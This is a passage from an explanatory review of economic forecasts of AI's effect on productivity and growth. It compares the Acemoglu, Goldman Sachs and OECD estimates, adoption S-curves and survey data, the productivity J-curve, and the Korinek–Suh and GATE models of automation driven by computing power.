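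Trials may also find gains that the formula cannot count as savings. *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (2025) describes randomised experiments on a large online retail platform with millions of users. Sales rose mainly because more visitors bought something, rather than because each buyer spent more. The tools made it easier to find products and learn about them, and inexperienced shoppers gained most. The benefit came from better matches between shoppers and products, which a measure of labour saved per task would miss. But the national gain is likely to be smaller than the platform's, because some of those shoppers would otherwise have bought from a competitor.

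### What other forecasters change

Other forecasters use similar arithmetic but define the inputs differently or omit one. The table shows the main choices, several as Cunningham summarises them.

| Projection | Exposed work | Part of it that AI affects | Saving or gain | Added growth a year (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 20% | 23% | 27% of labour cost | 0.07, TFP |
| Arnon | 40% | 23% | 25%, rising to 40% | 0.15, TFP |
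| *Miracle or Myth* | varies by sector | projected adoption | 30% of cost | 0.25–0.6, TFP |
| Aghion and Bunel | 60% | 50% | 40% of labour cost | 0.68, TFP |
| Goldman Sachs | up to 25% replaceable | all | not given | about 1.5, labour productivity |
| Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek | 60% | all | 30% more output per worker | about 1.8, output |

Goldman Sachs economists examined 13 of the 39 kinds of work activity in O\*NET, across more than 900 occupations. They assumed that AI could handle tasks up to level 4 on a seven-point difficulty scale, and excluded outdoor and physical jobs. They also assumed that AI would replace workers in jobs where it could do at least half of the tasks, which put 7 percent of US employment at risk. In jobs where it could do 10 to 49 percent of the tasks, they assumed it would help workers, which covered another 63 percent of employment. They calculated that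 productivity would rise 15 percent over ten years.

Neither Goldman Sachs nor Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek discount their totals for unprofitable tasks. Goldman Sachs's ten-year period begins only after most firms have adopted AI, and Baily and his colleagues apply their 30 percent gain to all cognitive work. Multiplying by Acemoglu's 23 percent would reduce Goldman Sachs's 15 percent to 3.5 percent, and the other team's 18 percent to about 4 percent. Most of the gap between these optimistic forecasts and the cautious ones therefore comes from the 23 percent figure, which is taken from a study of computer vision.

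Arnon uses the same 23 percent as Acemoglu, but his exposure figure is twice as high, so AI affects about 9 percent of the economy instead of 4.6 percent. That explains most of the difference between their totals for 2035.

The OECD paper *Miracle or Myth* assumes a saving of 30 percent, close to Acemoglu's, so its larger result comes from other inputs. It replaces the profitability test with projected adoption rates and calculates the gain for each sector. It also models two opposing effects. When AI makes legal or computer services cheaper, the firms that buy them also save money, which raises the total. But sectors where AI helps little, such as personal care, grow as a share of spending, which lowers the total. Later work by the same economists on the G7 finds gains up to 50 percent smaller in several countries than in the US and Britain, because finance and computer services make up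 less of their economies and adoption is slower.

Forecasters also borrow from one another, so several similar figures are not independent confirmation. Economists at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) assumed AI would add 1.5 percentage points a year to productivity growth, citing Goldman Sachs and Baily and his colleagues as support. In their model, GDP was almost 30 percent higher after ten years. The size of that result depends on the two cited forecasts, neither of which the BIS economists tested.

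The choice of horizon also has a large effect on the yearly rate among the low projections. The IMF economists who projected 0.2 points a year for Europe started from Acemoglu's values of 19.9, 23 and 27 percent. They projected a total of about 1 percent over five years instead of ten, because they thought the framework could not capture AI's longer-term effects on how economies work. Acemoglu's total of 0.66 percent comes to 0.07 points a year over ten years, but would come to 0.13 over five.

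Work for the European Central Bank kept Acemoglu's framework but used new GPT-4 ratings of 16,937 tasks. It estimated a gain of 3.5 percent over ten years for the euro area, about five times Acemoglu's figure for the US. Adjusting for how ready each country is to use AI reduced the estimate to 2.9 percent.

### Estimates from earlier technologies

Aghion and Bunel also made an estimate without the formula, by assuming that AI would raise labour productivity growth by as much as it rose when earlier technologies spread. European labour productivity grew by 1.8 percent a year from 1899 to 1913 and by 3.1 percent from 1921 to 1932, as factories reorganised around electricity, an increase of 1.3 points. In the US, growth rose by 0.8 points, from 1.4 percent in 1984–1995 to 2.2 percent in 1996–2007, as firms adopted computers and the internet. Their estimate for AI is therefore 0.8 to 1.3 points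 a year.

These figures are for labour productivity, while the formula's 0.68 points are for TFP. Multiplying 0.68 by the usual ratio of about 1.5 gives roughly one point, near the middle of the historical range. This agreement gives only weak support to Aghion and Bunel's inputs, because the historical method also has weaknesses.

It attributes the whole rise in growth to one technology, although trade, wars and government policy also changed over those decades. It also considers only two technologies, which economists remember because growth rose when they spread. A sample that included disappointing inventions would give a lower average. After each wave, growth fell below its rate before the wave began, to 1.4 percent in Europe after 1932 and 1.0 percent in the US after 2007.

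Aghion and Bunel blame part of the American slowdown on a lack of competition. They argue that the largest technology companies grew powerful enough to discourage new firms, and they worry that this could happen sooner with AI, because the same companies already control much of the data and computing power it needs. However, their estimates leave out any help that AI gives to research, which could raise growth.

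The timing of the gains is the weakest part of the comparison with electricity. Early electric factories kept the layout of water-powered mills, with one central shaft driving every machine. Productivity rose only when firms gave each machine its own small motor and could arrange the machines in the order of the work, about thirty years after the invention. For AI, Aghion and Bunel count from the 1990s, when programs that learn from data began to replace hand-written rules, and conclude that the gains should arrive within the next few years. Counting from the launch of ChatGPT would put them in the early 2050s.

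## How do economists model the speed of adoption?

The standard formula gives the size of AI's effect but not its timing, so forecasters also need to project changes over time in the adoption share, the fraction of suitable work on which people use AI.

### Three ways to set the pace

The simplest method is to assume what share of exposed work will be done with AI by the end of the period. Acemoglu uses 23 percent, his figure for the share on which AI is profitable, although firms can take decades to adopt a profitable technology.

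Other economists model adoption as an S-shaped curve, usually a logistic one. A few firms start, others copy them as the tools get cheaper and better understood, and adoption slows when the remaining firms are those with the least to gain.

A third method assumes that AI will spread as earlier technologies did. Arnon combines the adoption curves of personal computers, the internet, cloud computing and smartphones, and extends the result to 35 years after launch. He dates each technology's launch to its first mass-market product, such as the IBM PC in 1981 for personal computers or ChatGPT in 2022 for generative AI. In his data, 40 to 50 percent of workers were using a new technology ten years after its launch, and adoption slowed sharply after that. He expects businesses to have almost fully integrated generative AI into production within about fifteen years.

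Arnon then multiplies Acemoglu's formula by one more number:

TFP gain so far = long-run TFP gain × adoption rate

The adoption rate here is a share of only the profitable tasks, so it can reach 100 percent while AI still does less than a quarter of exposed work.

### Working out an S-curve

The logistic formula is

d(t) = D / (1 + e^(−κ(t − T)))

where d(t) is the adoption share at time t, D is the ceiling, T is the date at which adoption reaches half the ceiling, and κ (kappa) is the slope. The slope is easiest to understand through the ratio d/(D − d), which compares the work that has switched with the work that has not. This ratio grows by a factor of e^κ every year, so two points on the curve are enough to find the slope:

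κ = ln(later ratio ÷ earlier ratio) ÷ years between them

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the AI developer Anthropic, uses this curve with a ceiling of 100 percent. It assumes that people used AI on 10 percent of suitable work in mid-2026. In its scenarios, that share reaches 20, 40 or 60 percent at the start of 2030. In the 40 percent case, the ratio of suitable work done with AI to suitable work done without it rises sixfold, from 10/90 to 40/60. Dividing the natural logarithm of 6, which is 1.79, by 3.5 years gives a slope of 0.51 per year.

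| Share at start of 2030 | Slope per year | Date of reaching 50% | Years from 10% to 90% | Share in mid-2036 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.23 | end of 2035 | 19 | 53% |
| 40% | 0.51 | late 2030 | 9 | 95% |
| 60% | 0.74 | mid-2029 | 6 | 99% |

The three values for 2030 are assumptions, and Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to them. The starting point is also partly a guess. If the true share in mid-2026 was 5 percent, a slope of 0.51 would give 24 percent in 2030 instead of 40. If it was 15 percent, the same slope would give 51 percent.

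### Firms, workers and tasks

The US Census Bureau asks businesses every two weeks whether they have used AI in the last two weeks. The share answering yes rose from 17.3 percent in mid-November 2025 to 24.6 percent in early October 2026, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a consultant's compilation of the Census data. The figure for the two weeks to 1 November was 25.0 percent.

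The Census Bureau has changed the wording of its question twice, which interrupts the series. Until November 2025 it asked about AI used "in producing goods or services", and it then began asking about "any of its business functions". Allen (2026) reports in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, a Federal Reserve note, that the new question raised the figure for manufacturing by 159 percent. AI Frontiers cites Census figures below 10 percent in most sectors as support for the sceptics, but those figures seem to come from the older, narrower question.

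The second change came in October 2026, after a presidential order renamed the technology. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*, found that the survey now asks about "Super Intelligence or SI (formerly referred to as Artificial Intelligence or AI)". IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* reported that the share of firms answering "do not know" rose from 9.6 to 13.9 percent in the first results after the change. No one has established that the new name caused this rise. The share answering yes fell from 24.6 to 24.2 percent, but among firms that answered yes or no, use rose from 27 to 28 percent, so the fall probably does not mean that firms were giving up AI.

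Other surveys give far higher numbers. Allen compares three from late 2025:

| What the survey counts | Share |
|---|---|
| Firms that use AI | 18% |
| Workers who use generative AI at work | 41% |
| Workers who use it daily | 12% |
| Workers employed at firms that use AI | 78% |

Imagine an economy with one firm of 910 people and nine firms of ten people each, where only the large firm uses AI. Ten percent of firms use AI, but that firm employs 91 percent of workers. If 40 percent of its staff use AI, then 36 percent of all workers do. If each of them uses it for a tenth of their suitable work, and everyone has the same amount of such work, AI is involved in less than 4 percent of suitable work. The growth formula requires this last number, which none of the surveys measures.

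Allen thinks such differences in what the surveys count explain most of the gap. Firm size also matters, since firms with 250 or more employees make up only 0.9 percent of US firms but employ 56 percent of workers. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper, weights the bureau's own survey by employment, which raises the figure from 18 to 32 percent and so explains 14 of the 60 points between 18 and 78 percent. Most of the rest must come from who answers and what they count as use. The 78 percent comes from senior executives, who may know more about their firm's AI use than whoever fills in the Census form, or may be more eager to report it.

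Korinek and colleagues choose 10 percent because firms that have adopted AI use it on few tasks, and only some of the time. A rough check supports this figure. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed almost 6,000 executives in four countries and found that the executives use AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week, or about 4 percent of a 40-hour week. If 40 percent of their work suits AI, as Arnon estimates for the US economy, they use it for about 9 percent of suitable work. Executives are not typical workers, though, and if AI makes tasks quicker, the hours spent using it understate the share of work done with it.

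Payments data also show that most use is light. The FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that more than half of US businesses paid for AI in September 2026, but its data cover customers of the payments company Ramp, which are unusually digital businesses. Inc. Russia (2026) reported that the median Ramp customer spent about $16 per employee on AI in October, compared with $10,200 for the median firm in the top 1 percent.

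### How fast is the curve rising?

The surveys roughly indicate the slope of adoption, but they are a poor guide to its level in the growth formula. If the Census share of firms using AI follows a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100 percent, its rise from November 2025 to early October 2026 implies a slope of about 0.5 a year. In Allen's figures, the share of workers who use generative AI at work rose from 31 to 41 percent in the year to November 2025, which implies a slope of 0.42. The slope for daily users is 0.31.

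These slopes lie between the slow and middle scenarios, and none is close to 0.74. But they measure how fast people start using AI. The share of tasks can grow faster if existing users do more with it, and Inc. Russia's figures suggest that some do. Spending by Ramp's customers rose only 1.65 percent in October, while the average price of processing a million tokens (the fragments of text that AI companies charge for) fell 21 percent. If both figures describe the same purchases, usage grew by more than a quarter in one month.

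Firms' own plans are another guide to the speed of adoption. A working paper from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis, as summarised by TechInformed, compares the plans firms reported to the Census with their actual use of AI six months later. In 2023 firms expected the share using AI to grow by over a quarter in six months, but it grew by only 14 percent. By late 2025 their expectations were close to the outcome, as just over 20 percent expected to use AI within six months and just over 21 percent did.

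### Earlier technologies

*Hybrid Corn* (1957), the economist Zvi Griliches's study of how American farmers took up higher-yielding seed, made the logistic curve a standard tool for modelling adoption. Griliches fitted a separate curve to each state and found that farmers switched faster where the new seed raised profits more. Adoption in Iowa rose from about 10 to 90 percent in roughly four years, faster than in any of the AI scenarios. The country as a whole took much longer, because breeders had to develop varieties for each region's climate and seed companies served the most profitable regions first. AI that needs customising for each firm may also spread unevenly.

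Paul David's *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990) is the standard account of slow diffusion. Electric motors supplied less than 5 percent of the mechanical power in US factories in 1899, almost two decades after the first central power stations opened, and took about two more decades to pass half. On a logistic curve, that implies a slope of around 0.15 a year. Owners had little reason to scrap steam-driven factories that still worked.

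Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn, in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010), studied 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention, although the delay was shorter for newer technologies. This delay includes the time a technology takes to reach a country, which has been short for AI because people can use chatbots over the internet.

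Generative AI has reached workers faster than the technologies in Arnon's comparison. Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming, who run the survey behind the 41 percent figure, found that 26 percent of US workers used generative AI at work in the second half of 2024. A year later, when ChatGPT was three years old, the share was close to what the earlier technologies reached after ten years.

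The comparison somewhat overstates AI's lead over earlier technologies. An office worker in 1984 needed an employer willing to buy a computer, while a worker today can open a free chatbot on a computer already on the desk. Arnon's curves for earlier technologies also mix measures. For computers and the internet he counts workers who use them, for cloud computing he counts everyone employed at a firm that uses it, and for smartphones he counts industries in which at least 2 percent of job adverts mention them. The cloud measure resembles the one that gives 78 percent for AI. Even so, AI's early lead is large enough that Arnon's path probably understates the number of users. It is much less clear whether it also understates the amount of work they do with AI.

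### The productivity J-curve

Before firms benefit from adoption, they also have to spend money on training staff, cleaning up their data and changing how work passes from one person to another. National accounts mostly treat this spending as a running cost, although it creates lasting assets. Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson showed in *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021) that this makes productivity statistics too low at first and too high later.

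If a firm's 100 people produce 100 units a year, and five of them spend a year redesigning the ordering system so that AI can run it, output falls to 95. Measured productivity drops by 5 percent, even though the firm has built a new system. The next year, all 100 people work in production and make 110 units. Measured productivity jumps by 16 percent, but the firm is only 10 percent more productive than when it started, and part of that gain is the return on the earlier year's work.

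Brynjolfsson and his colleagues applied the idea to computers. After counting the hidden investment that went with hardware and software, they estimated that US TFP was 15.9 percent above the official level at the end of 2017.

Unmeasured spending on reorganisation could easily hide the gains in the smaller AI projections. If US firms raised this spending from nothing to 2 percent of GDP over four years, measured growth would be about half a percentage point lower in each of those years. Arnon expects AI to add only 0.09 points in 2027. Low productivity growth in the first years of AI is therefore weak evidence against a large eventual gain.

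Low measured growth isn't evidence of a J-curve by itself, since a technology that does nothing would also produce it. The J-curve explanation needs signs that firms are making hidden investments in adoption, and so far the signs are mixed. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) describes a survey of 2,473 graduates of a Goldman Sachs training programme. Only 18 percent of the AI users among them had fully integrated it into their core operations, and 74 percent had no formal policy on how employees should use it. Many of these firms may not have begun the costly investments. Hidden investment also lowers measured growth only while it is rising, so the J-curve can't explain low growth indefinitely.

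### Can AI speed up its own adoption?

According to AI Frontiers, electrification took about 40 years and computerisation about 20. Optimists argue that AI will take less time because, unlike electric motors, it can do some of the work of adoption itself. It can write the software that connects it to a firm's old systems, prepare compliance documents and train staff.

Sceptics answer that the slow steps are decisions, which more paperwork or code doesn't speed up. Before a hospital lets AI read scans, regulators have to approve the device, insurers have to agree to pay for it, and courts or legislators have to settle who is liable when it misses a tumour. The OECD's list of obstacles for smaller firms, reported in IT-Online's *AI adoption accelerates, but major gaps between businesses and generations* (2026), includes shortages of finance and skills, legal uncertainty and difficulty connecting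 AI to existing systems. AI can help most with connecting systems and somewhat with skills, but it can't lend a firm money or settle the law.

Both arguments can be right about different parts of the process, so AI's effect on the speed of adoption depends on how long each part takes. Suppose adoption would take ten years to go from 10 to 90 percent of suitable work, with four years spent on software and paperwork and six on reorganisation and approvals. If AI eliminated the time spent on software and paperwork, adoption would take six years and the slope would rise from 0.44 to 0.73, almost as steep as in Korinek and colleagues' fastest scenario. If software and paperwork took only one of the ten years, eliminating that time would raise the slope only to 0.49.

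AI Frontiers proposes health care as a test, because if regulation slows adoption anywhere, it should do so there. So far it has not. In Kent Applied's figures, 27.6 percent of health and social care businesses used AI in early October 2026, compared with 24.6 percent of all businesses. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because a doctor's office that uses AI only to write up notes counts as a user. The sector's twelve-week average lead also narrowed from 2.9 to 1.8 percentage points during the year.

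The Census series gives the optimists some support. Its implied slope was about 0.4 from November 2025 to April 2026 and nearly 0.6 from April to September, whereas under a logistic curve it would have stayed constant. Self-accelerating adoption would produce this pattern, but so would better or cheaper models, and half a year of survey data is limited evidence. Adoption also seems to be faster where AI fits into existing work, such as engineering and customer support, which don't usually require a regulator's approval. According to Inc. Russia, engineering departments accounted for 72 percent of the AI spending by Ramp's customers that Ramp could classify in October, and customer support's share grew from 0.8 percent in June to 13.3 percent in October.

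### What the choice does to a ten-year forecast

To isolate the effect of each method, the table holds everything else fixed. In Acemoglu's formula, using AI on all exposed work would raise TFP by 2.9 percent. The table applies that figure to the growth in adoption between mid-2026 and mid-2036, starting from 10 percent adoption in every row.

| Adoption assumption | Share in mid-2036 | TFP gain over the decade | Points a year |
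|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed share | 23% | 0.37% | 0.04 |
| Logistic, slope 0.23 | 53% | 1.24% | 0.12 |
| Logistic, slope 0.51 | 95% | 2.45% | 0.24 |
| Logistic, slope 0.74 | 99% | 2.58% | 0.26 |

The gain in the first row is below Acemoglu's 0.66 percent because some of his gain would already have happened by mid-2026. The two steeper curves give almost the same gain because both are close to the ceiling by 2036. But over the three and a half years to the start of 2030, the fastest curve gives five times the gain of the slowest. The speed of adoption therefore matters less, and the ceiling more, as the forecast period gets longer. If AI is never cost-effective for more than 23 percent of exposed work, the decade's gain cannot exceed 0.37 percent, however steep the curve.

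With an S-curve, AI's projected contribution to growth also depends on which year a forecaster quotes. The contribution peaks when adoption reaches half its ceiling. On the fastest curve, AI adds about 0.5 percentage points to TFP growth in mid-2029 but only 0.01 in mid-2036. On the slowest curve, it adds about 0.17 points in mid-2036, more than in any other scenario at that time.

Arnon's projection gives a similar idea of how much timing can matter. The TFP gain he projects almost doubles between 2035 and 2055, to nearly 3 percent. If firms did by 2035 everything he expects them to do by 2055, his ten-year estimate would rise to about 0.3 percentage points a year. That overstates the effect of faster adoption, because adoption accounts for only part of the gain after 2035.

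## Do the models let AI keep improving until it can do every task?

An adoption curve shows how quickly firms take up AI, but the AI they take up in 2036 will probably be able to do more than the AI of 2026. Cunningham (2025), in *The Curve & Economic Impacts of AI*, observes that most economists' forecasts treat AI as a one-time shock to the economy, and so assume little further progress.

Cunningham's table of forecasts largely supports him. It lists the main assumptions behind 12 of its 14 entries. Going by those lists, AI takes on new kinds of task from year to year only in Korinek and Suh's scenarios and in GATE. Goldman Sachs held AI's ability constant at level 4 of 7, and the BIS economists did not model ability.

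Some of the other models allow more than a one-time shock. Arnon lets the savings on each task grow, and Aghion and Bunel let AI become cheap enough to be profitable on more work. In both cases AI gets better or cheaper at tasks it could already do, but the set of tasks it can do stays the same.

Leaving out AI's progress toward doing every task explains less of the low growth projections than it seems to. If AI could help with all work rather than 20 percent of it, Acemoglu's formula would give a TFP gain of 3.3 percent over ten years instead of 0.66 percent. If AI were also profitable on all of that work, the gain would be 14.4 percent, or about 1.4 points a year. That would roughly double TFP growth in many rich countries but fall far short of explosive growth, because the formula includes only the money saved on work the economy already does.

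Models in which AI keeps improving give much higher growth projections because machines replace workers outright, and an economy can build machines much faster than it can raise people. Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, call this the main lesson of the research on explosive growth.

Economists may also expect AI to improve but leave that improvement out of their models. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, reports a survey in which the median academic economist expected substantial advances in AI by 2030. But the group's median forecast for US growth was 2.5 percent a year, half a point above the typical official or private forecast. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026), a personal essay, attributes the disagreement between the two groups to bottleneck tasks, which economists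 expect to limit growth however good AI becomes.

### Ranking tasks by computation

Korinek and Suh split work into much smaller pieces than O\*NET does. Teaching economics is a single task in O\*NET, but it involves recalling theories, preparing slides, reading students' faces and grading their work. They argue that new jobs only recombine such pieces, so the list of pieces can stay fixed while jobs change. For example, someone who writes prompts for a chatbot defines a goal, reads the result and judges it, and people did all of those things before chatbots existed.

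They rank these small tasks by how much computation a machine needs for each, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. This ranking differs from how hard people find the tasks. A computer can add two numbers in one operation, whereas a human brain probably uses the equivalent of billions. Walking over rough ground feels effortless to a person but takes a machine a great deal of computation.

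An automation index, I, marks the most demanding task that machines can do, and it grows at a constant rate g:

I(t) = I₀e^(gt)

People can do every task, but machines can do only those below this threshold. The steady growth is an assumption based on Moore's law (the doubling of chip performance about every two years) and on the computation used to train leading AI systems, which had been doubling about every six months.

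If there is a limit to how much computation a human task can require, the index reaches that limit in finite time, and machines can then do every task. If there is no limit, the index passes more tasks every year but never all of them. In *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024), Korinek calls the distribution of task difficulty the main difference between the scenarios. The table shows the share of tasks that only people can do, calculated from the model's settings.

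| Scenario | Start | After 5 years | After 10 years | After 20 years | Long-run growth a year | Wages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business as usual (no limit) | 39% | 37% | 35% | 32% | about 2% | Rise with output |
| Full automation in 20 years | 39% | 29% | 20% | 0% | 18% | Rise slightly, then collapse |
| Full automation in 5 years | 39% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 18% | Collapse after about 3 years |

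Korinek and Suh chose the distributions to match an estimate by Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, who said in May 2023 that AGI might arrive in 5 to 20 years.

### Where the 18 percent comes from

Once machines can do every task, output in the model is A(K + L), where K is capital, L is labour and A is the output that one more unit of either produces in a year. Extra capital never runs short of workers to operate it, so its return never falls. Growth then settles at

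(A − ρ − δ) / η = (0.50 − 0.04 − 0.10) / 2 = 0.18

In the formula, δ is the share of capital that wears out each year, ρ is how much households prefer consumption now to consumption next year, and η is their reluctance to let consumption vary over time. The formula does not include the date of full automation, so the 5-year and 20-year scenarios have the same long-run growth rate.

The 18 percent growth rate is sensitive to A. If A were 0.3 instead of 0.5, growth would be 8 percent. Nobody has observed a fully automated economy in which to measure A.

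Growth also depends on how much people save. The model's 18 percent growth requires households to invest 56 percent of output forever. *GATE* puts the world's current saving rate at about 27 percent, and at that rate the same fully automated economy would grow by only 3.5 percent a year. People might well save far more if capital returned 40 percent a year after depreciation, as it does in this model, but that is an assumption about how households behave rather than about AI.

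Wages collapse before machines can do every task. While labour is scarce, automating a task lets plentiful capital take it over and frees people for work that only they can do. This stops when the share of automated tasks passes K/(K + L), where K is capital and L is labour. Capital starts at 4.6 units for each unit of labour, so the threshold starts at 82 percent. Beyond it, some people have to do tasks that machines can also do, and they cannot earn more than the machines. Saving raises the threshold by adding capital, so the timing of the collapse depends on how fast automation advances relative to saving.

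Cunningham's table lists a fall in wages of about 85 percent, which matches a separate example where capital is fixed and ten times as plentiful as labour. With the settings of the main scenarios, wages fall 64 percent, from 1.40 to 0.50.

If task difficulty has no limit, the result depends on how fast the human share of tasks shrinks. With the same settings, if the share shrinks by less than 9 percent a year, wages and output both grow at twice the rate of the decline, so a 1 percent annual decline gives 2 percent growth, the business-as-usual rate. Between 9 and 18 percent, output growth reaches its ceiling of 18 percent and wages rise more slowly. Above 18 percent, wages collapse even though some work always remains for people.

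Korinek and Suh also combine a burst of rapid automation with a long tail of tasks that law or custom reserves for people. Wages collapse at first, but firms keep adding capital, and around the ninth year labour becomes scarce enough for wages to grow again.

The argument for a limit is that the human brain is a finite computer. This is a good reason to think that some machine could do whatever people do, but a much weaker basis for estimating how much computation today's methods would need to build it. People may also want a human priest or judge even if a machine could do the job, in which case some paid work would remain however far the index rises.

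A scarce natural resource would change the results more. If minerals or land earn a tenth of income and their supply is fixed, wages in the business-as-usual case peak after about ten years. Labour stops being scarce after about 25 years, and output eventually levels off.

### GATE and the cost of computing power

In Korinek and Suh's model the index rises by itself, and nobody pays for it. In GATE, AI improves only if someone spends money on it. An imaginary planner, who wants to make consumption over time as valuable as possible, makes all the choices:

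1. Investment buys chips and pays for research into better chips and better AI software.
2. Chips and software together determine "effective compute", the number of operations adjusted for software efficiency. Software that gets the same result with half the operations doubles it.
3. The planner uses some of this computing power to train larger models, which can do more kinds of task. The rest runs the models, which supplies "digital workers" for the tasks AI can already do.
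4. Digital workers, people and ordinary capital produce output.
5. Part of that output pays for the next round of investment.

Harder tasks need more computing power per digital worker. GATE's default is 10^15 operations a year for the easiest tasks and 10^24 for the hardest, compared with a total of 10^28 a year available to run AI in 2025. If AI had been able to do the hardest tasks that year, all of that computing power would have provided about 10,000 digital workers, compared with 3.6 billion human workers.

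A formula converts the size of the largest training run into the share of tasks that AI can do. By default, the share stays at 10 percent until the largest run reaches about 10^30.6 effective operations, then rises by about 15 percentage points with every tenfold increase until it reaches 100 percent at 10^36.5. The largest training run at the start of 2025 used about 5 × 10^25.

The end point comes from Ajeya Cotra, who estimated in 2020 how much computation it would take to train transformative AI by comparing it with the human brain and with evolution. Her estimates run from about 10^33 to 10^41 FLOP. The starting point depends on what Erdil and colleagues call the FLOP gap, for which they admit they have only weak evidence. They based its default value partly on studies that predicted substantial automation within a decade, including the exposure ratings by Eloundou and colleagues, so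 the model's start date for automation depends partly on other people's forecasts of that date.

The table shows how this uncertainty affects the share of tasks that AI could do at the start of 2035. It assumes that training grows 100,000-fold in ten years, the trend that Erdil and colleagues cite. The gap setting is the fraction of the distance to full automation, counted in tenfold steps, over which automation takes place. GATE also lets the planner use a model beyond its trained ability by using more computing power to run it. The last column assumes the maximum, which uses up to 100,000 times as much computing power per task.

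| Operations for full automation | Gap setting | New automation starts at | Share in 2035, training only | Share in 2035, maximum spent on running |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^36.5 (default) | 0.55 (default) | 10^30.6 | 12% | 50% |
| 10^36.5 | 0.4 | 10^32.2 | 10% | 31% |
| 10^36.5 | 0.8 | 10^27.9 | 40% | 66% |
| 10^33 | 0.55 | 10^29.0 | 48% | 100% |
| 10^41 | 0.55 | 10^32.6 | 10% | 17% |

Every row lies within the range that GATE allows, and the results run from no progress since 2025 to full automation.

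Potlogea and Ho, who helped build GATE, were surprised by how early growth accelerates in the model. World growth can exceed 20 percent a year when AI can do only 30 percent of tasks, and it passes 30 percent a year when AI can do between 50 and 70 percent of tasks. This is partly because GATE by default lets displaced workers move to the remaining tasks immediately and at no cost.

Growth of 20 percent a year cannot last long at that stage unless AI keeps taking on new tasks. With the default settings, raising AI's share of tasks from 10 to 30 percent increases output by about 90 percent, even if digital workers are unlimited and other capital has caught up. At 20 percent a year, the economy would grow that much in three and a half years.

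Three optional settings slow growth in the model. One makes investors ignore most of the benefit that AI research brings to others. Another makes them unsure whether AI will ever do more than 30 percent of tasks, and the last prevents displaced workers from changing jobs. With all three on, the world economy still grows by 12 percent a year when AI can do 40 percent of tasks, and growth becomes explosive around full automation.

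### Why don't investors behave like the model?

The planner in GATE would have invested $25 trillion in AI in 2025. That is almost a quarter of world output and about 125 times the model's starting figure of $200 billion for actual yearly spending on computing power. Stargate, the data-centre project that OpenAI announced in 2025, was to cost $500 billion in total.

The $25 trillion figure is based on the roughly $50 trillion a year that workers around the world earn. If AI will eventually do all of their work, reaching that point even a year or two sooner is worth an enormous sum. Potlogea and Ho therefore think the world may be investing too little.

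Investors who stood to gain that much would presumably be spending more, so the objection is that they know something the model leaves out. Potlogea and Ho accept this is possible and suggest several explanations. AI companies may keep only a small part of the value they create. Investors may expect governments to restrict AI or tax the profits heavily, or they may doubt that robots can do physical work cheaply. But the settings for research benefits and investor uncertainty together reduce the planner's spending only from 24 to about 15 percent of output, and Potlogea and Ho say they can't identify the main cause of the remaining gap.

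The planner in the default run probably invests so much largely because it knows exactly how much computing power full automation will take. A real investor faces a range from 10^33 to 10^41, a gap of about 16 years at the recent trend in training. Someone who might have to wait until the 2050s for a return has good reason not to commit a quarter of the world's output now.

The mismatch casts more doubt on GATE's dates than on its mechanism. If the recent trend continued, training runs in 2027 would still be too small for AI to take on any new tasks under the default settings, even with maximum spending on running models. GATE's projection of 23 percent growth that year therefore depends on spending that has not happened. Lower investment delays automation, but it does not show that growth would be slow once AI could do most work.

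GATE also assumes that firms use AI for a task as soon as it can do it, and it ignores the market power of AI companies, which could keep prices high and use low. Other critics think GATE is too conservative because it rules out rapid self-improvement through software alone, which would require automated research. Potlogea and Ho are wary of adding constraints on growth until the results look sensible, because the modeller would then be choosing the answer. They conclude that nobody can justify putting the chance of explosive growth this century below 1 percent or above 99 percent. Few forecasters are that confident, so this conclusion rules out very little.

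### From computing power to jobs

Economists could test the curve in GATE directly by giving a fixed sample of real work tasks, weighted by pay, to AI systems trained with increasing amounts of computation. They would measure the share of tasks each system finished unaided to an employer's standard, and what it cost to run. Under GATE's defaults, that share should stay flat at first and then rise by about 15 percentage points with each tenfold increase in effective compute.

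Nobody has done this for the whole economy. The exposure ratings of 2023 record opinions about one generation of tools. The computer vision studies by Svanberg and colleagues and by Li and colleagues (2026) come closest, but vision tasks make up only a small part of paid work. Cunningham asks for better measures of AI's capabilities, more theory about them, and bottom-up models of how they grow.

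Erdil and colleagues infer even the starting value of 10 percent, partly from the share of world output spent on computing and partly from a study by Acemoglu and Restrepo of how automation changed American work between 1987 and 2017. Both sources mostly reflect ordinary computers and industrial machinery rather than modern AI.

Benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare AI systems, are a poor substitute for such a measurement. They consist mainly of problems with checkable answers, the kind Acemoglu calls easy to learn. A system can therefore go from failing a benchmark to getting a perfect score without showing how much of a doctor's or manager's day it could handle. Scores also don't measure the damage a mistake would do or the time people spend checking the work.

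Effective compute is an imperfect measure of ability. Some software improvements let AI do the same things with less computing power but add no new abilities, and GATE counts both kinds of improvement in the same way. Computing power may also stop being the right measure at large scales. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph estimated in 2024 that delays in moving data between chips could severely limit training somewhere between 10^28 and 10^31 actual operations. GATE's default ceiling on software progress is a 10,000-fold gain, so full automation would take at least 10^32.5 actual operations, which is above that range. With the maximum computing power used for running models, it would take about 10^30, which is within the range.

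A curve fitted to today's systems also gives little information about the hardest tasks. In GATE's setting for uncertain investors, for example, the planner starts with several possible curves and can discard one only when training reaches a size at which that curve departs from what AI has actually done. Two curves that agree up to the largest size reached so far fit the evidence equally well, even if one ends in full automation and the other levels off at 30 percent.

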